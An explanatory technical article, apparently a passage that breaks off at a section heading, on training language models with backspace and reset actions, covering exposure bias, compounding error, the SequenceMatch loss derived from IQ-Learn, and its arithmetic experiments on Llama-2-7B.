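# Backspace and reset actions in language models: how they are trained and whether recovery generalizes

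## Why a language model cannot take back a token

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes text in tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word or punctuation mark from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program that runs the model draws one token from those probabilities, appends it to the text, and feeds the longer text back to the model. This repeats until the program draws a special end-of-text token. Researchers call such a model autoregressive because each token depends on the ones before it.

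Each pass through this loop adds a token, and the usual vocabulary has no entry that means "delete". The network's architecture allows one, however, and since 2023 several research groups have trained models with an undo action, an output that removes text the model has written. *SequenceMatch* (Cundy and Ermon, 2023) uses a backspace token, which deletes the last token. Work on unsafe answers either uses a reset token, which discards the whole answer so far, or removes only a marked part of the answer. How useful these actions are depends on how much harm a wrong token does if it stays.

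### Training on text that the model did not write

Developers first train a language model by maximum likelihood (MLE, the E standing for estimation). They take a real text, present each beginning of it to the model, and adjust the model so that the token which actually came next gets a higher probability. For a text of tokens x₁ to x_N, the loss (the number that training pushes down) is

$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

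A model that gave every real next token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. The prefix, meaning the text up to that point, is on the right of the bar and always comes from the dataset. A prefix that never appears there adds nothing to the loss, so MLE leaves the model's behaviour on such prefixes "essentially undetermined", as Cundy and Ermon point out. These prefixes are out of distribution (OOD), unlike anything in training. The model may still handle them sensibly, since neural networks often generalize, but the loss does not measure whether it does.

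When the model generates, it continues its own prefixes. Language researchers call the worry about this mismatch exposure bias. Robotics researchers had met the same problem earlier in imitation learning, where a machine learns to act from recordings of an expert. The simplest method, behavioural cloning, records the states the expert visited and the action the expert took in each, then fits a policy (a rule that picks an action given a state) to copy those actions. MLE is behavioural cloning in which the state is the text so far, the action is the next token and the experts are human authors.

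Recordings of a driver who stays on the road do not show what to do when the car has two wheels on the grass. A policy trained to copy that driver therefore has no example to follow if it drifts onto the grass, and it will probably drift further. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) describe this as compounding error in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, whose test problems included steering a car in a racing game. One mistake leads to states in which further mistakes are more likely. If the policy errs with probability ε in the states the expert visits, and the loss at each step is at most 1, then its total loss over T steps can exceed the expert's by up to T²ε.

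*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains the square with a short argument. The first error falls on step t with probability ε(1−ε)^(t−1). If the learner never recovers, it loses all T−t+1 remaining steps. Summing the expected loss over all t gives a total that grows with the square of T as long as ε is small.

### The 13% calculation

Suppose each token has a 1% chance of introducing an unrecoverable error. The probability that a text has no errors is then 0.99^200, or about 13%, for 200 tokens and under 2% for 400. Under the "completely lost" rule from the last paragraph, an average of about 114 of the 200 tokens come at or after the first error. If each error spoiled only its own token, an average of two tokens would be spoiled.

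The training loss gives little warning of this. In the same toy setting the average loss per token is only about 0.01 above its minimum. Cundy and Ermon make the point in general form: the measured divergence grows in proportion to the length n, roughly as nε, while the chance of reaching the end without an error shrinks as (1−ε)^n. (Their text prints 1−(1−ε)^n for that chance, evidently a slip.)

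The 13% rests on two assumptions. The error rate has to be the same at every token, whatever happened earlier, and no later token may repair an error. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, state both openly when they use the same arithmetic, and they note that Yann LeCun, the AI researcher, made similar ones in a 2023 talk with a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". They turn the formula round to ask how long a task can get before the chance of a perfect run falls to some level s, given an accuracy of p per step:

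$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

A model with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without an error, and one with 99.9% accuracy has an even chance of completing about 693. The formula is rather encouraging, because small gains in accuracy allow much longer tasks. The error rate is also not fixed at 1%. When Sinha and colleagues asked the leading models of 2025 to add up long lists of numbers in a single reply, GPT-5 managed 2,176 additions with at least 80% of its totals correct. If no errors were repaired, that would require an error rate of about one in 10,000 per addition.

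The assumption about repair matters more here, as a second theorem from Ross and colleagues shows. Let u be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards, and let ε now be the error rate in the states that the learner itself visits. The extra cost is then at most uTε. If the expert can get back on course within a few steps, u is a small constant and the extra cost grows linearly with T instead of quadratically. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that no imitation method can avoid quadratic growth without extra assumptions like this one.

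A delete key makes u small because an expert who has one can undo a wrong token in one move. It does not reduce ε, since the model still has to press the key at the right moment. Ordinary behavioural cloning has no examples of this, because finished human text does not contain the states in which the key is needed.

### Do ordinary models recover without help?

In *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested whether a model's own errors make its later text worse. The work is old for this field. A first version appeared in 2019, and the main model was a 16-layer network trained on part of a collection of Wikipedia articles totaling about 100 million words. The idea behind the test still holds up. If a model's own prefixes derail it, replacing them with human-written ones should make the next stretch of text clearly better.

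He and colleagues gave the model a 20-token opening from a real article, followed by a prefix of 20 to 100 tokens taken from real text or written by the model. They scored the next 20 tokens the model wrote with standard measures such as BLEU, which counts short word sequences that also occur in real text. They then divided the score after a real prefix by the score after a model-written one. If exposure bias is present, this ratio should be well above 1 and rise as the prefix gets longer.

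The ratios were about 1.01 or below and hardly changed with length. With BLEU, the ratio at 100 tokens was 1.003 ± 0.005. A stricter measure compared the model's next-word probabilities with those of a larger model, used as ground truth. It showed a loss of 1 to 2%, which also did not grow with length. Human raters scored continuations of 60-token prefixes on a scale from 0 to 5. Quality scored 3.61 after real prefixes and 3.59 after model-written ones, and consistency with the context scored 3.93 and 3.80.

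He et al. also damaged the prefixes on purpose. Shuffling the words of a real prefix raised the BLEU ratio to between 1.06 and 1.11, and replacing 30% of the tokens at random caused a loss of around 10%. The harm faded the longer they let the model write before scoring it, an effect they call self-recovery.

This is limited evidence of recovery, because BLEU rewards text that resembles Wikipedia, and a fluent falsehood can resemble it as closely as a true statement. In one of the samples, a model-written prefix to an article on Air Vice Marshal Frank Headlam is followed by the grammatical but false claim that he flew Mitsubishi Zero fighters "in large numbers" in the weeks after the war. He and colleagues concede that a model that ignored its context would pass their test, and they limit the finding to open-ended text. A reply, *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022), analysed generation as imitation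 learning and concluded that errors accumulate and degrade the text, and that perplexity, the usual summary of next-token loss, does not capture this.

The model's own mistakes reduced its performance by about 1%, while mistakes inserted by the experimenters reduced it by about ten times as much. The two kinds of error are different inputs, so a result about one need not apply to the other.

Sinha and colleagues challenged the assumption of a constant error rate, using newer models and a task in which each reply is clearly right or wrong. The model gets a dictionary that gives each of 100 five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn it receives a word and must reply with the running total. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the right replies are 88 and then 57. In the single-turn scoring, a turn counts as correct if the model adds the new number correctly to its previous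 total, even if that total was wrong, so an early mistake does not by itself count against later turns.

All but the smallest models Sinha and colleagues tried were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best of this group, Qwen3-32B, had less than an even chance of having made no mistakes, and accuracy on single turns kept falling as the conversation went on. To test whether length alone caused the decline, they rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the earlier replies was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, accuracy was somewhat below its starting level, which is the effect of length. The more errors they planted, the further it fell. Length affected larger models less, and some with over 200 billion parameters were close to perfect with a fully correct history, but errors in the history still lowered their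 accuracy. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. They attribute it to models predicting likely continuations, since another wrong answer is likely to follow a string of wrong answers.

This does not hold for all models. Versions of Qwen3 trained through reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning before each answer performed no worse at turn 100, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The training may have weakened the tendency to continue a pattern. The software also strips the reasoning of earlier turns from the history, which may help by making each turn start largely afresh. The experiment does not separate these two explanations.

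It is less certain how far the effect extends beyond sums. Sinha and colleagues read through logs of failed runs by AI agents on three benchmarks with more realistic tasks, and judged that a similar effect occurred in roughly 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld. They labeled the failures by hand using a loose criterion, and they warn that it is hard to judge whether each step is correct in such tasks.

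Neither assumption behind the 13% figure fully holds, and correcting them would move the figure in opposite directions. A small model writing loose prose gradually returned to fluent text, while much stronger models doing exact bookkeeping got worse as the number of errors in their context increased. An undo action could help more in bookkeeping, where a wrong step stays wrong and makes another more likely.

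### Deleting an error and correcting it later

A model without an undo action can still write "wait, that is wrong" and continue with a better answer, as current models often do. However, the reader can still see the wrong text, and it stays in the context from which the model predicts its next token. This may be harmless for an arithmetic error, but an apology after dangerous instructions does little good.

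Two side experiments by Sinha and colleagues bear on the difference. In one, they told the models to recheck the previous total on every turn, with all the old errors still in view. Gemma3 models did better at first, but the rechecking used up the available context and they collapsed sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing and sometimes made new mistakes during the check. In the other experiment, they kept only the most recent turns, and accuracy improved as they kept fewer. This is only weak evidence for removal. The cut-off removed good turns along with bad ones, the model did not choose what to remove, and the method works because the latest total is the only earlier result needed to compute the next one.

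Plain deletion also removes any record of the mistake. The context returns to exactly what it was before the wrong token, and so do the model's probabilities for the next token. A second draw will most likely avoid the wrong token if it was an improbable one, but will most likely repeat it if it was the most probable one. A written correction, by contrast, leaves a record in the context that the first attempt failed.

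### The training methods that later work builds on

After training a model by maximum likelihood estimation (MLE) on a large body of text, developers train it further to shape how it answers. Three methods for this further training are common in work on undo actions.

Supervised fine-tuning continues MLE on a smaller set of prompts with good answers. It is still behavioural cloning, but with a more carefully chosen expert. To teach an undo action this way, someone has to produce examples in which the undo action follows a mistake.

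Preference optimization trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better. The common version, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. It compares both probabilities with those from a frozen copy of the starting model, which discourages the new model from differing too much from the original.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program or a second model scores them, and training makes the choices that led to high scores more probable. Unlike behavioural cloning, this trains the model on states it reaches by itself, and researchers proposed reinforcement learning as a remedy for exposure bias as early as 2015. But an action the model never tries earns no reward, so the first deletions usually have to come from another source.

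## Text generation as a decision process with a backspace action

Cundy and Ermon describe text generation as a Markov decision process with the same states and actions as behavioural cloning, plus a backspace action. A Markov decision process is the standard model in reinforcement learning for anything that acts step by step. It has states, actions, a rule that gives the next state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

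In SequenceMatch, a state is any partial text, and the process starts from a text that holds only a begin token. Each token in the vocabulary has an action that appends it. The backspace action removes the last token, or does nothing if only the begin token remains. Each action has one fixed outcome, so only the model's choice of action is random. After an end-of-text token the state never changes, so a finished text can be treated as an endless run of identical steps. The model supplies the policy p(a|s), the probability of action a in state s. Without backspace, this process is ordinary autoregressive generation.

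The backspace token is an action and never becomes part of a state. If the model generates "a", then "b", then a backspace, its next input is only "a".

### Why the only edits are at the end

The framework would allow other edits, such as replacing a word in the middle, but they would be slow. When a transformer (the architecture behind current language models) generates text, the program stores intermediate results for every token so that the network only has to process the newest one at each step. The results for a token depend on that token and everything before it. If a model has written 200 tokens and then changes the 50th, the results for the first 49 remain valid, but the network has to recompute those for the 50th and the 150 after it.

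Appending a token leaves all the stored results valid. Removing the last token does too, since the program only drops the last entry, and Cundy and Ermon describe the overhead as negligible. To avoid reprocessing old tokens, an edit must keep an unbroken beginning of the old text, so it can only delete tokens from the end and add new ones there. A reset token also meets this condition, because it has the same effect as a long run of backspaces.

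### The occupancy measure

Once a model can delete, it can reach the same text by many routes, and a partial text can occur more than once on a single route. The probability of a whole text is then an awkward thing to compare. Cundy and Ermon compare the occupancy measure instead, which records how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there:

$$\rho(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\, p(a \mid s) \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t P(s_t = s)$$

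Here P(s_t = s) is the probability that the text at step t is s. The factor 1−γ makes the weights add up to 1.

If a model takes the actions a, b, backspace, c, the text is "a" at steps 1 and 3. With γ = 0.9, that state has a weight of 0.1 × (0.9 + 0.729) = 0.163, compared with 0.09 if it were visited only at step 1. The weight splits by action into 0.09 for the pair ("a", append b) and 0.073 for the pair ("a", append c). The state "ab" has a weight of 0.081, all of it from the pair ("ab", backspace).

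These numbers also show the effect of leaving a mistake in place. Suppose that no text in the dataset begins with "ab". A model that deletes the "b" immediately puts a weight of 0.081 on a state that never occurs in the data. If it keeps writing instead, every state from step 2 onwards begins with "ab", and their total weight is 0.9² = 0.81, ten times as much. A training objective that compares occupancies therefore favors deletion when an imperfect model makes a mistake.

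Writing a token and then deleting it delays all later text by two steps. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, that text carries 0.81 of the weight it would otherwise have had. The delay hardly matters when γ is close to 1, and long texts need such a γ anyway, because at 0.9 the hundredth step would have a weight of about 0.00003.

### How much deletion could help

Section 1's toy model gave a 200-token text a 13% chance of having no errors when each token had a 1% chance of being wrong. Now let the model delete each wrong token at once with probability d and draw again with the same odds. Write e for the chance that the token finally left in place is wrong. Either the first draw is wrong and stays, or it is wrong, the model deletes it, and the whole procedure starts over:

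$$e = \varepsilon(1-d) + \varepsilon d\, e \quad\Rightarrow\quad e = \frac{\varepsilon(1-d)}{1-\varepsilon d}$$

With ε = 0.01 and d = 0.5, the surviving error rate is about 0.5% per token, and about 37% of 200-token texts have no errors. Raising d to 0.9 increases the error-free share to 82%. An average text then needs fewer than two deletions, so the extra work is slight.

This assumes no false undos. If the model also deletes correct tokens with probability f, the surviving error rate becomes

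$$e = \frac{\varepsilon(1-d)}{\varepsilon(1-d) + (1-\varepsilon)(1-f)}$$

When f equals d, this reduces to ε, so a model that deletes at random gains nothing. The gain depends on how well the model tells wrong tokens from right ones. Occasional false undos do fairly little harm. If a model removes 90% of wrong tokens and 10% of right ones, about 80% of its texts are still error-free, though it makes some 24 deletions per text.

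### From two occupancies to a loss

The target of training is the occupancy of human text, ρ_data. Cundy and Ermon define it using the probabilities with which real texts continue, and they set the probability of backspace to zero. The model's occupancy is ρ_θ, where θ denotes the model's parameters. If the two occupancies are equal, the model makes the same choices as the human writers in every state that human text reaches.

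To bring them together, training needs a divergence, a number that is zero when two distributions agree and positive when they differ. Nobody knows the true probability of a given human text, so it has to be a divergence that a program can estimate from samples. This one qualifies:

$$d(\rho_\theta, \rho_{\text{data}}) = \max_r \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[\phi(r(s,a))] - \mathbb{E}_{\theta}[r(s,a)]$$

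The two 𝔼 terms are averages over the data's occupancy and the model's. The function r, called the critic, assigns a number to every pair of a text and a next action. The critic makes the difference large by assigning high values to steps that are more common in the data and low values to steps that are more common in the model's output. The function φ is concave, which limits how much ever larger values of r can increase the difference. Each choice of φ gives a different divergence, and φ(x) = x − x²/4 gives the χ² (chi-squared) divergence. The best critic for χ² is 2(1 − ρ_θ/ρ_data), which is +1 on a step that is half as common in the model's output as in the data and −2 on one that is twice as common.

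The model has to make this quantity small while the critic makes it large. Generative adversarial networks also train two networks against each other, and they are hard to train. The way around this comes from *IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021), an imitation method for robotics and games that Cundy and Ermon co-authored. With one expert demonstration on a simulated humanoid robot, IQ-Learn scored 5,227, compared with 5,313 for the expert and 233 for the adversarial method GAIL.

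Garg and colleagues start by subtracting an entropy bonus H, the average of −log p(a|s) over the model's own steps, from the quantity that the policy minimizes. Entropy is high when the policy spreads its probability over many actions. For any fixed critic there is then a single best policy with a simple formula. To write it down one needs the soft Q-function, which adds the discounted value of what follows to the critic's score for one step:

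$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')}$$

Here s′ is the text after action a, and V is the value of a state. (With random transitions, γV(s′) would be an average over possible next states, but here there is only one.) The best policy is

$$p(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')}}$$

A language model already computes its probabilities with this formula. Its last layer produces a score, or logit, for each token, and the model exponentiates and normalizes the logits to get the probabilities. The logits, written ℓ(a|s), can therefore serve as the Q-values.

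The next move runs the first equation backwards. Garg and colleagues call the result the inverse soft Bellman operator:

$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma V(s')$$

For a fixed policy, Q-functions and critics provably correspond one to one. A set of logits therefore determines both a policy and a critic, so training only has to find the best logits and no longer needs a separate network as the adversary.

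One awkward piece remains, the average of the critic over the model's own texts plus the entropy bonus. Substituting the formula for r turns it into the average of V(s) − γV(s′). Along any sequence of states, the discounted terms cancel in pairs:

$$[V(s_0) - \gamma V(s_1)] + \gamma[V(s_1) - \gamma V(s_2)] + \cdots = V(s_0)$$

So the whole piece equals (1−γ)V(s₀), where s₀ is the empty text. What is left is an objective over logits alone, which training pushes up:

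$$J(\ell) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[\phi(\ell(a \mid s) - \gamma V(s'))\big] - (1-\gamma)V(s_0)$$

The first term rewards a high logit for the action the human writer took, relative to the value of the resulting text. The second term stops the logits from rising everywhere at once. Garg and colleagues found that estimating the second term from starting states alone led to overfitting. Because the cancellation works for any sequence, they instead estimated it from V(s) − γV(s′) along sampled sequences, half from the expert and half from the policy. SequenceMatch does the same with human and generated text.

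### How the loss differs from maximum likelihood

Write δ for ℓ(a|s) − γV(s′), the critic's score for one step. If one uses only human text for the second term, the χ² version of the objective simplifies to

$$J(\ell) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[\log p(a \mid s)] - \tfrac{1}{4}\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[\delta^2]$$

The first part of the objective is the usual log-likelihood, except that the token at step t has a weight proportional to γ^t. The second is a penalty that ties the logit of each chosen token to the value of the text it leads to, whereas MLE compares a logit only with the other logits in the same state. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies this form of IQ-Learn to language models, without using any generated text, and calls it temporal-difference-regularized MLE. On small subsets of the XSUM summarization data, plain MLE overfitted strongly,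 and the penalty reduced the overfitting.

Cundy and Ermon connect their loss to MLE through α, the weight on the entropy bonus, which is 1 in the formulas above. With α restored, the first term of the objective is the average of φ(αδ)/α over the data. They use φ(x) = −e^(−x) for the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which MLE minimizes. As α goes to zero, φ(αδ)/α approaches δ plus a constant. The γV(s′) in δ then cancels against the matching part of the second term, leaving only the discount-weighted log-likelihood.

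Any φ with slope 1 at zero gives the same limit as KL, including x − x²/4, the version of χ² in the SequenceMatch appendix. The main text instead uses x − x²/(4α), where α cancels out and the penalty does not shrink as α does. How close SequenceMatch is to MLE for a small α therefore depends on which version the code uses.

### The χ²-mixture divergence

The plain χ² critic, 2(1 − ρ_θ/ρ_data), has no lower limit. It is −98 for a step that is 50 times as frequent in the model's output as in the data, and minus infinity for a step that never occurs in the data. This is a serious problem for text, because almost any long passage that a model generates does not appear in the data.

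SequenceMatch therefore compares the data with an even mixture of the data and the model's own output. In the loss, this means penalizing δ² on generated text as well:

$$J(\ell) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[\log p(a \mid s)] - \tfrac{1}{4}\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[\delta^2] - \tfrac{1}{4}\mathbb{E}_{\theta}[\delta^2]$$

Garg and colleagues had introduced the extra penalty because it worked. The connection with a mixture comes from Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023), in *LS-IQ*, who showed that the best critic is now

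$$r^*(s,a) = 2\,\frac{\rho_{\text{data}} - \rho_\theta}{\rho_{\text{data}} + \rho_\theta}$$

This always lies between −2 and 2. A step 50 times too common scores −1.92 instead of −98.

Al-Hafez and colleagues also found a gap in the derivation. The simple formula for the best policy holds only when the penalty depends solely on expert data. If the penalty also covers the model's own steps, the policy can reduce it by taking different steps, which changes the best policy. They correct for this with a second learned function that predicts future penalties. Cundy and Ermon's loss has no such correction, so its link to the mixture divergence is approximate.

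The penalty on generated text matters more for recovery than its place in the formula suggests, because the model learns about its own bad states only through this penalty, apart from what the network generalizes from other texts. By the cancellation above, generated text contributes only V(s₀) to the second term, whatever mistakes it contains. Cundy and Ermon say they included generated text in that term in the hope of reducing variance.

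In the state "ab" from the earlier example, where "b" was a mistake, that penalty is smallest when the logit for backspace equals γV("a") and the logit for continuing with "c" equals γV("abc"). Backspace is then more likely than "c" if "a" has a higher value than "abc". In principle, a model could learn to delete this way without an example of deletion. But the good text doesn't necessarily have the higher value, because V includes the entropy bonus, which is large where the model is unsure what to write. The penalty also covers only actions that the model tries, so it provides no signal about backspace if the model never uses it.

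*Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains why SequenceMatch, unlike the method the paper proposes, needs generated text. SequenceMatch's delete action lets the model revise a token during sampling, and a fixed dataset doesn't contain these revisions.

### Checking the chain example

Cundy and Ermon motivate the χ² divergence with a toy problem. The data follow a chain of n tokens, and at each token the model has probability ε of leaving the chain for text that never occurs in the data. It therefore stays on the chain to the end with probability (1−ε)^n. They write that the χ² divergence equals "the squared probability of staying in the data distribution". That cannot be right, because a perfect model always stays on the chain and would have a divergence of 1 instead of 0.

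The formula in their main text averages (P_θ/P_data − 1)² over the data. On the chain this comes to (q − 1)², the squared probability of leaving. This average covers only texts that occur in the data, whereas the usual definition of χ² is infinite if the model can write a text that never occurs in the data. Their appendix uses a different formula, which averages (P_data/P_θ − 1)² over the model's texts and comes to 1/q − 1. The table gives the values for ε = 0.01.

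| Divergence | Value on the chain | 200 tokens | 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL, averaged over the data (MLE) | −ln q | 2.01 | 4.02 |
| KL, averaged over the model's texts | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| χ², main-text formula, data only | (1−q)² | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| χ², appendix formula | 1/q − 1 | 6.5 | 54.7 |
| χ² to the mixture | (1−q)/(1+q) | 0.76 | 0.96 |

The last row also shows a small error in *LS-IQ*, which gives ½ as the upper limit of the mixture divergence. The chain's divergence exceeds ½ at 200 tokens, and the limit is 1 by the paper's own definition. The argument for stability still holds because it only requires a finite upper limit.

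Every finite entry in the table depends on q alone and rises as q falls. All of these measures would therefore rank any two models in the same order, and the KL value determines q exactly. So the chain does not show that training with χ² would produce a better model than training with KL.

The better argument for χ² is empirical. In a simulated moon-landing task with one expert demonstration and ten repetitions per divergence, Garg and colleagues found that χ², Hellinger and Jensen–Shannon did about equally well and KL did worse. However, controlling a spacecraft is very different from generating text. Jensen–Shannon also has a practical drawback, because its φ, log(2 − e^(−x)), goes to minus infinity as x approaches −0.69, and a language model's logits can easily produce such values.

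### A perfect imitator would never delete

The data policy gives backspace a probability of zero, so a model that matched it perfectly would never backspace. The action is useful only to a model that makes mistakes, and it should become rarer as the model improves. A low deletion rate can mean that a model makes few mistakes or that it fails to detect them.

Human text has no examples of deletion, so a model has to learn when to delete from another source. It could learn this from the penalty on generated text, subject to the doubts above, but Cundy and Ermon do not rely on the penalty alone. They also insert random tokens into some training texts, each followed by a backspace. They acknowledge that the model then learns under slightly different rules from those that apply when it generates.

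### A retry is a fresh draw

After a deletion, the model assigns the same probabilities to its next action as it did before the mistake, because the policy depends only on the state, which the deletion restores. The consequences below are inferences from the formulation, not experimental findings.

The 82% figure assumed that errors are spread evenly, with a 1% chance at each token. Suppose instead that a text has two hard spots where the model gives the wrong token a probability of 99%, and no risk elsewhere. The average error rate is almost the same. But if the model deletes a wrong token nine times out of ten, it draws about nine times on average at each hard spot and still leaves the wrong token there 91% of the time, so fewer than 1% of texts are free of errors.

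Backspace is best suited to errors caused by chance, such as when random sampling picks one of the many absurd tokens that the softmax formula always gives a little probability.

With deterministic decoding, the program always takes the most probable action. If "b" is the top choice after "a", and backspace is the top choice after "ab", the program will write and delete the same "b" until it reaches its length limit. A model with fully consistent values would avoid this loop, because the penalty that links the logit for backspace to the value of "a" also links the logit for "b" to the value of "ab". But a trained network is only approximately consistent. Random sampling eventually escapes the loop, though it may take many attempts.

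The lack of memory also makes it hard to correct a mistake that the model detects late. If ten tokens follow a wrong token, removing it takes eleven backspaces in a row. Nothing in the text shows that a deletion is under way, so after each backspace the model has to detect again that the remaining text is bad. If it chooses to backspace 90% of the time, independently at each step, it makes all eleven deletions in a row only 31% of the time.

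## Training SequenceMatch and what its tests showed

Cundy and Ermon tested SequenceMatch by training Llama-2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2023 and that is small by current standards. They first posted the work in June 2023, but the experiments below come from the revised version of May 2024, which was a poster at the machine learning conference ICLR.

### Planting wrong tokens in real text

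At each position in a real text, the training program has a small probability η of inserting a random token from the vocabulary, followed by a backspace. For example, "The cat sat" might become "The cat piano [backspace] sat".

Training raises the probability of an action called the label. After "The cat", the next token in the altered text is "piano", but using it as the label would teach the model to write nonsense. Cundy and Ermon keep "sat" as the label, so the model learns to delete "piano" without learning to write it.

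This step makes the rules in training differ from those at generation. In training, the human writer still chooses "sat", but with probability η a random token enters the text instead. When the trained model generates, the program always appends the token it drew.

The mismatch does little harm in plain behavioural cloning, since the label after "The cat" is "sat" on both visits. The SequenceMatch loss is more vulnerable because it ties the logit of the chosen token to the value of the text that comes next. At a planted mistake, that text is "The cat piano", so the loss pulls the logit for "sat" partly toward the value of a text that ends in the wrong word. The noise levels in the experiments included 0.02 and 0.2, which means this happens at about one position in fifty or one in five. A similar mismatch occurs when a text is too long for the model's context, because the program keeps the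 human writer's action as the label but forces an end-of-text token into the text.

Cundy and Ermon report that training with planted examples still works better than training without any. But each example contains only one random token, which is deleted immediately. An error found later takes a longer run of backspaces to remove, and the model can learn to produce those runs only from its own samples or by generalizing.

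### Turning a deletion into training input

Transformers train quickly because they process every position of a text in a single pass. A list of actions that includes a backspace doesn't fit this scheme, because "a, b, backspace" is not a text. The program has to convert the actions into four lists that the network can use:

- the input tokens
- the labels
- a mask, which determines which slots each slot can see
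- the position numbers, which tell the network where each token stands in the text.

Here is the conversion for a model that wrote "a", then "b", deleted the "b" and wrote "c".

| Slot | Action just taken | Input token | Visible slots | Position number | Label (next action) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (start) | begin token | 1 | 1 | a |
| 2 | a | a | 1, 2 | 2 | b |
| 3 | b | b | 1, 2, 3 | 3 | backspace |
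| 4 | backspace | a | 1, 4 | 2 | c |
| 5 | c | c | 1, 4, 5 | 3 | whatever follows |

The deletion happens in slot 4, where the program puts a copy of "a" instead of a backspace. It hides the first "a" and the "b" from the copy and gives the copy the first "a"'s position number. The copy then attends to the same context as the first "a" did, so the network computes the same probabilities for both. Slot 5 attends to the begin token, the copy and itself, which together make the text "a c".

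The copy is necessary because each slot has only one label. The original "a" already has the label "b", so the label for what to do after the deletion goes on the copy. If "b" was a planted mistake, only the label in slot 2 changes, from "b" to "c".

To handle several backspaces in a row, the algorithm keeps pointers to the last two tokens of the current text. The next backspace must hide the last token and copy the one before it. If the action in slot 5 had been another backspace, the algorithm would have hidden slots 1 and 4 and put a copy of the begin token in slot 5.

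Generation needs none of this. The program only drops the stored results for the deleted token and moves the position counter back by one.

### The shift from cloning to the new loss

Training starts with behavioural cloning alone, on the text with planted mistakes. This phase lasts 10,000 steps for arithmetic and 1,000 for web text. Cundy and Ermon then train on a weighted sum of the two losses:

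$$L = \beta L_{\text{BC}} + (1-\beta) L_{\text{SM}}$$

The weight on cloning, β, falls linearly from 1 to 0.2 over 2,000 steps, so training never drops cloning entirely.

One reason to start training cautiously is that the new loss treats logits as values, which they did not represent before. Adding 5 to every logit in a state leaves the probabilities unchanged but raises the state's value V by 5. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that an ordinary language model's logits can therefore imply arbitrarily wrong values, even when its probabilities are good.

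The new loss also requires text written by the model. Because generating text is slow, the program generates a fresh batch only once every 16 training steps for web text and once every 32 for arithmetic. It stores the batches in a replay buffer, from which each training step draws samples, and discards the oldest as new ones arrive. Cundy and Ermon justify the reuse by saying that samples from any policy will do. This is true of the term in which the values cancel along a sequence, but their appendix notes that the penalty on generated text requires text from the current policy. Reusing old samples therefore makes that penalty slightly out of date, by an amount that depends on how fast the model changes while a sample is in the buffer.

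Cundy and Ermon ran all of this on four graphics cards with 16 GB of memory each. To make the model fit, they used QLoRA, which compresses the model's weights to four bits each, freezes them, and trains small added matrices. They also trained the output layer, which got one new row for backspace.

### Arithmetic with random and digit mistakes

The main arithmetic test used addition and subtraction in different number bases. A typical question is "In base 7, what is -1240 - -4156?", and the answer is 2616. Cundy and Ermon trained on only 5,000 questions, to make differences in generalization visible, and tested on 200 others. They trained each model with two random seeds to get error bars.

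Cundy and Ermon compared three kinds of model. The first was trained by maximum likelihood estimation (MLE) on clean text. The second was trained with the same loss on text with planted mistakes and backspaces, so it could delete. Cundy and Ermon call this behavioural cloning, but "cloning with backspace" is a clearer name here. The third was trained with SequenceMatch.

The planted mistakes came in two types, and both appeared only in the solution. Random noise was any token from the vocabulary, so most of it looked nothing like a wrong sum. Digit noise was a random digit valid in the question's base, which is much closer to an error a model or person might make. Unlike random noise, digit noise has to be designed for each task.

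SequenceMatch reached 85–90% accuracy and beat both alternatives. How the gain varied with the noise is more informative:

- With no planted mistakes, SequenceMatch was only slightly better than the others. Cundy and Ermon's explanation is that the model could not learn how backspace works without a demonstration.
- With digit noise, both SequenceMatch and cloning with backspace improved. For cloning, the gain grew roughly in proportion to the amount of noise, and Cundy and Ermon attribute it to data augmentation, meaning that varied versions of the same examples make a small dataset go further.
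- With random noise, SequenceMatch improved somewhat and cloning did not.

In the no-noise experiment, which had no examples of deletion, the penalty on generated text apparently did not teach the model to delete, or not enough to matter. This is probably because an untrained backspace is one of some 32,000 tokens, so the model hardly ever generates it.

The random-noise result is the most interesting for recovery. Random tokens don't look much like arithmetic mistakes, so a model that had only learned to recognize inserted noise should not improve at arithmetic. Cloning produced no improvement, but SequenceMatch produced a small one. This fits the idea that the model learns what backspace does from random noise, then learns where to use it from its own samples. Accuracy on final answers can't confirm this, because it doesn't separate mistakes the model deleted from mistakes it never made.

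The sample is also small, at 200 questions. If the true accuracy is 87%, chance alone typically moves the score by about 2.4 percentage points. The broad ranking may still hold, but small differences between neighbouring noise levels could be due to chance.

Cundy and Ermon also tried the Jensen–Shannon divergence in place of χ², and accuracy fell to 60% with both types of noise. The gradients spiked often, even though they had replaced the part of the loss that goes to minus infinity with a straight line. They kept all other settings from the χ² runs, so the result is stronger evidence against this implementation than against Jensen–Shannon in general.

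### Web text and the missing comparison

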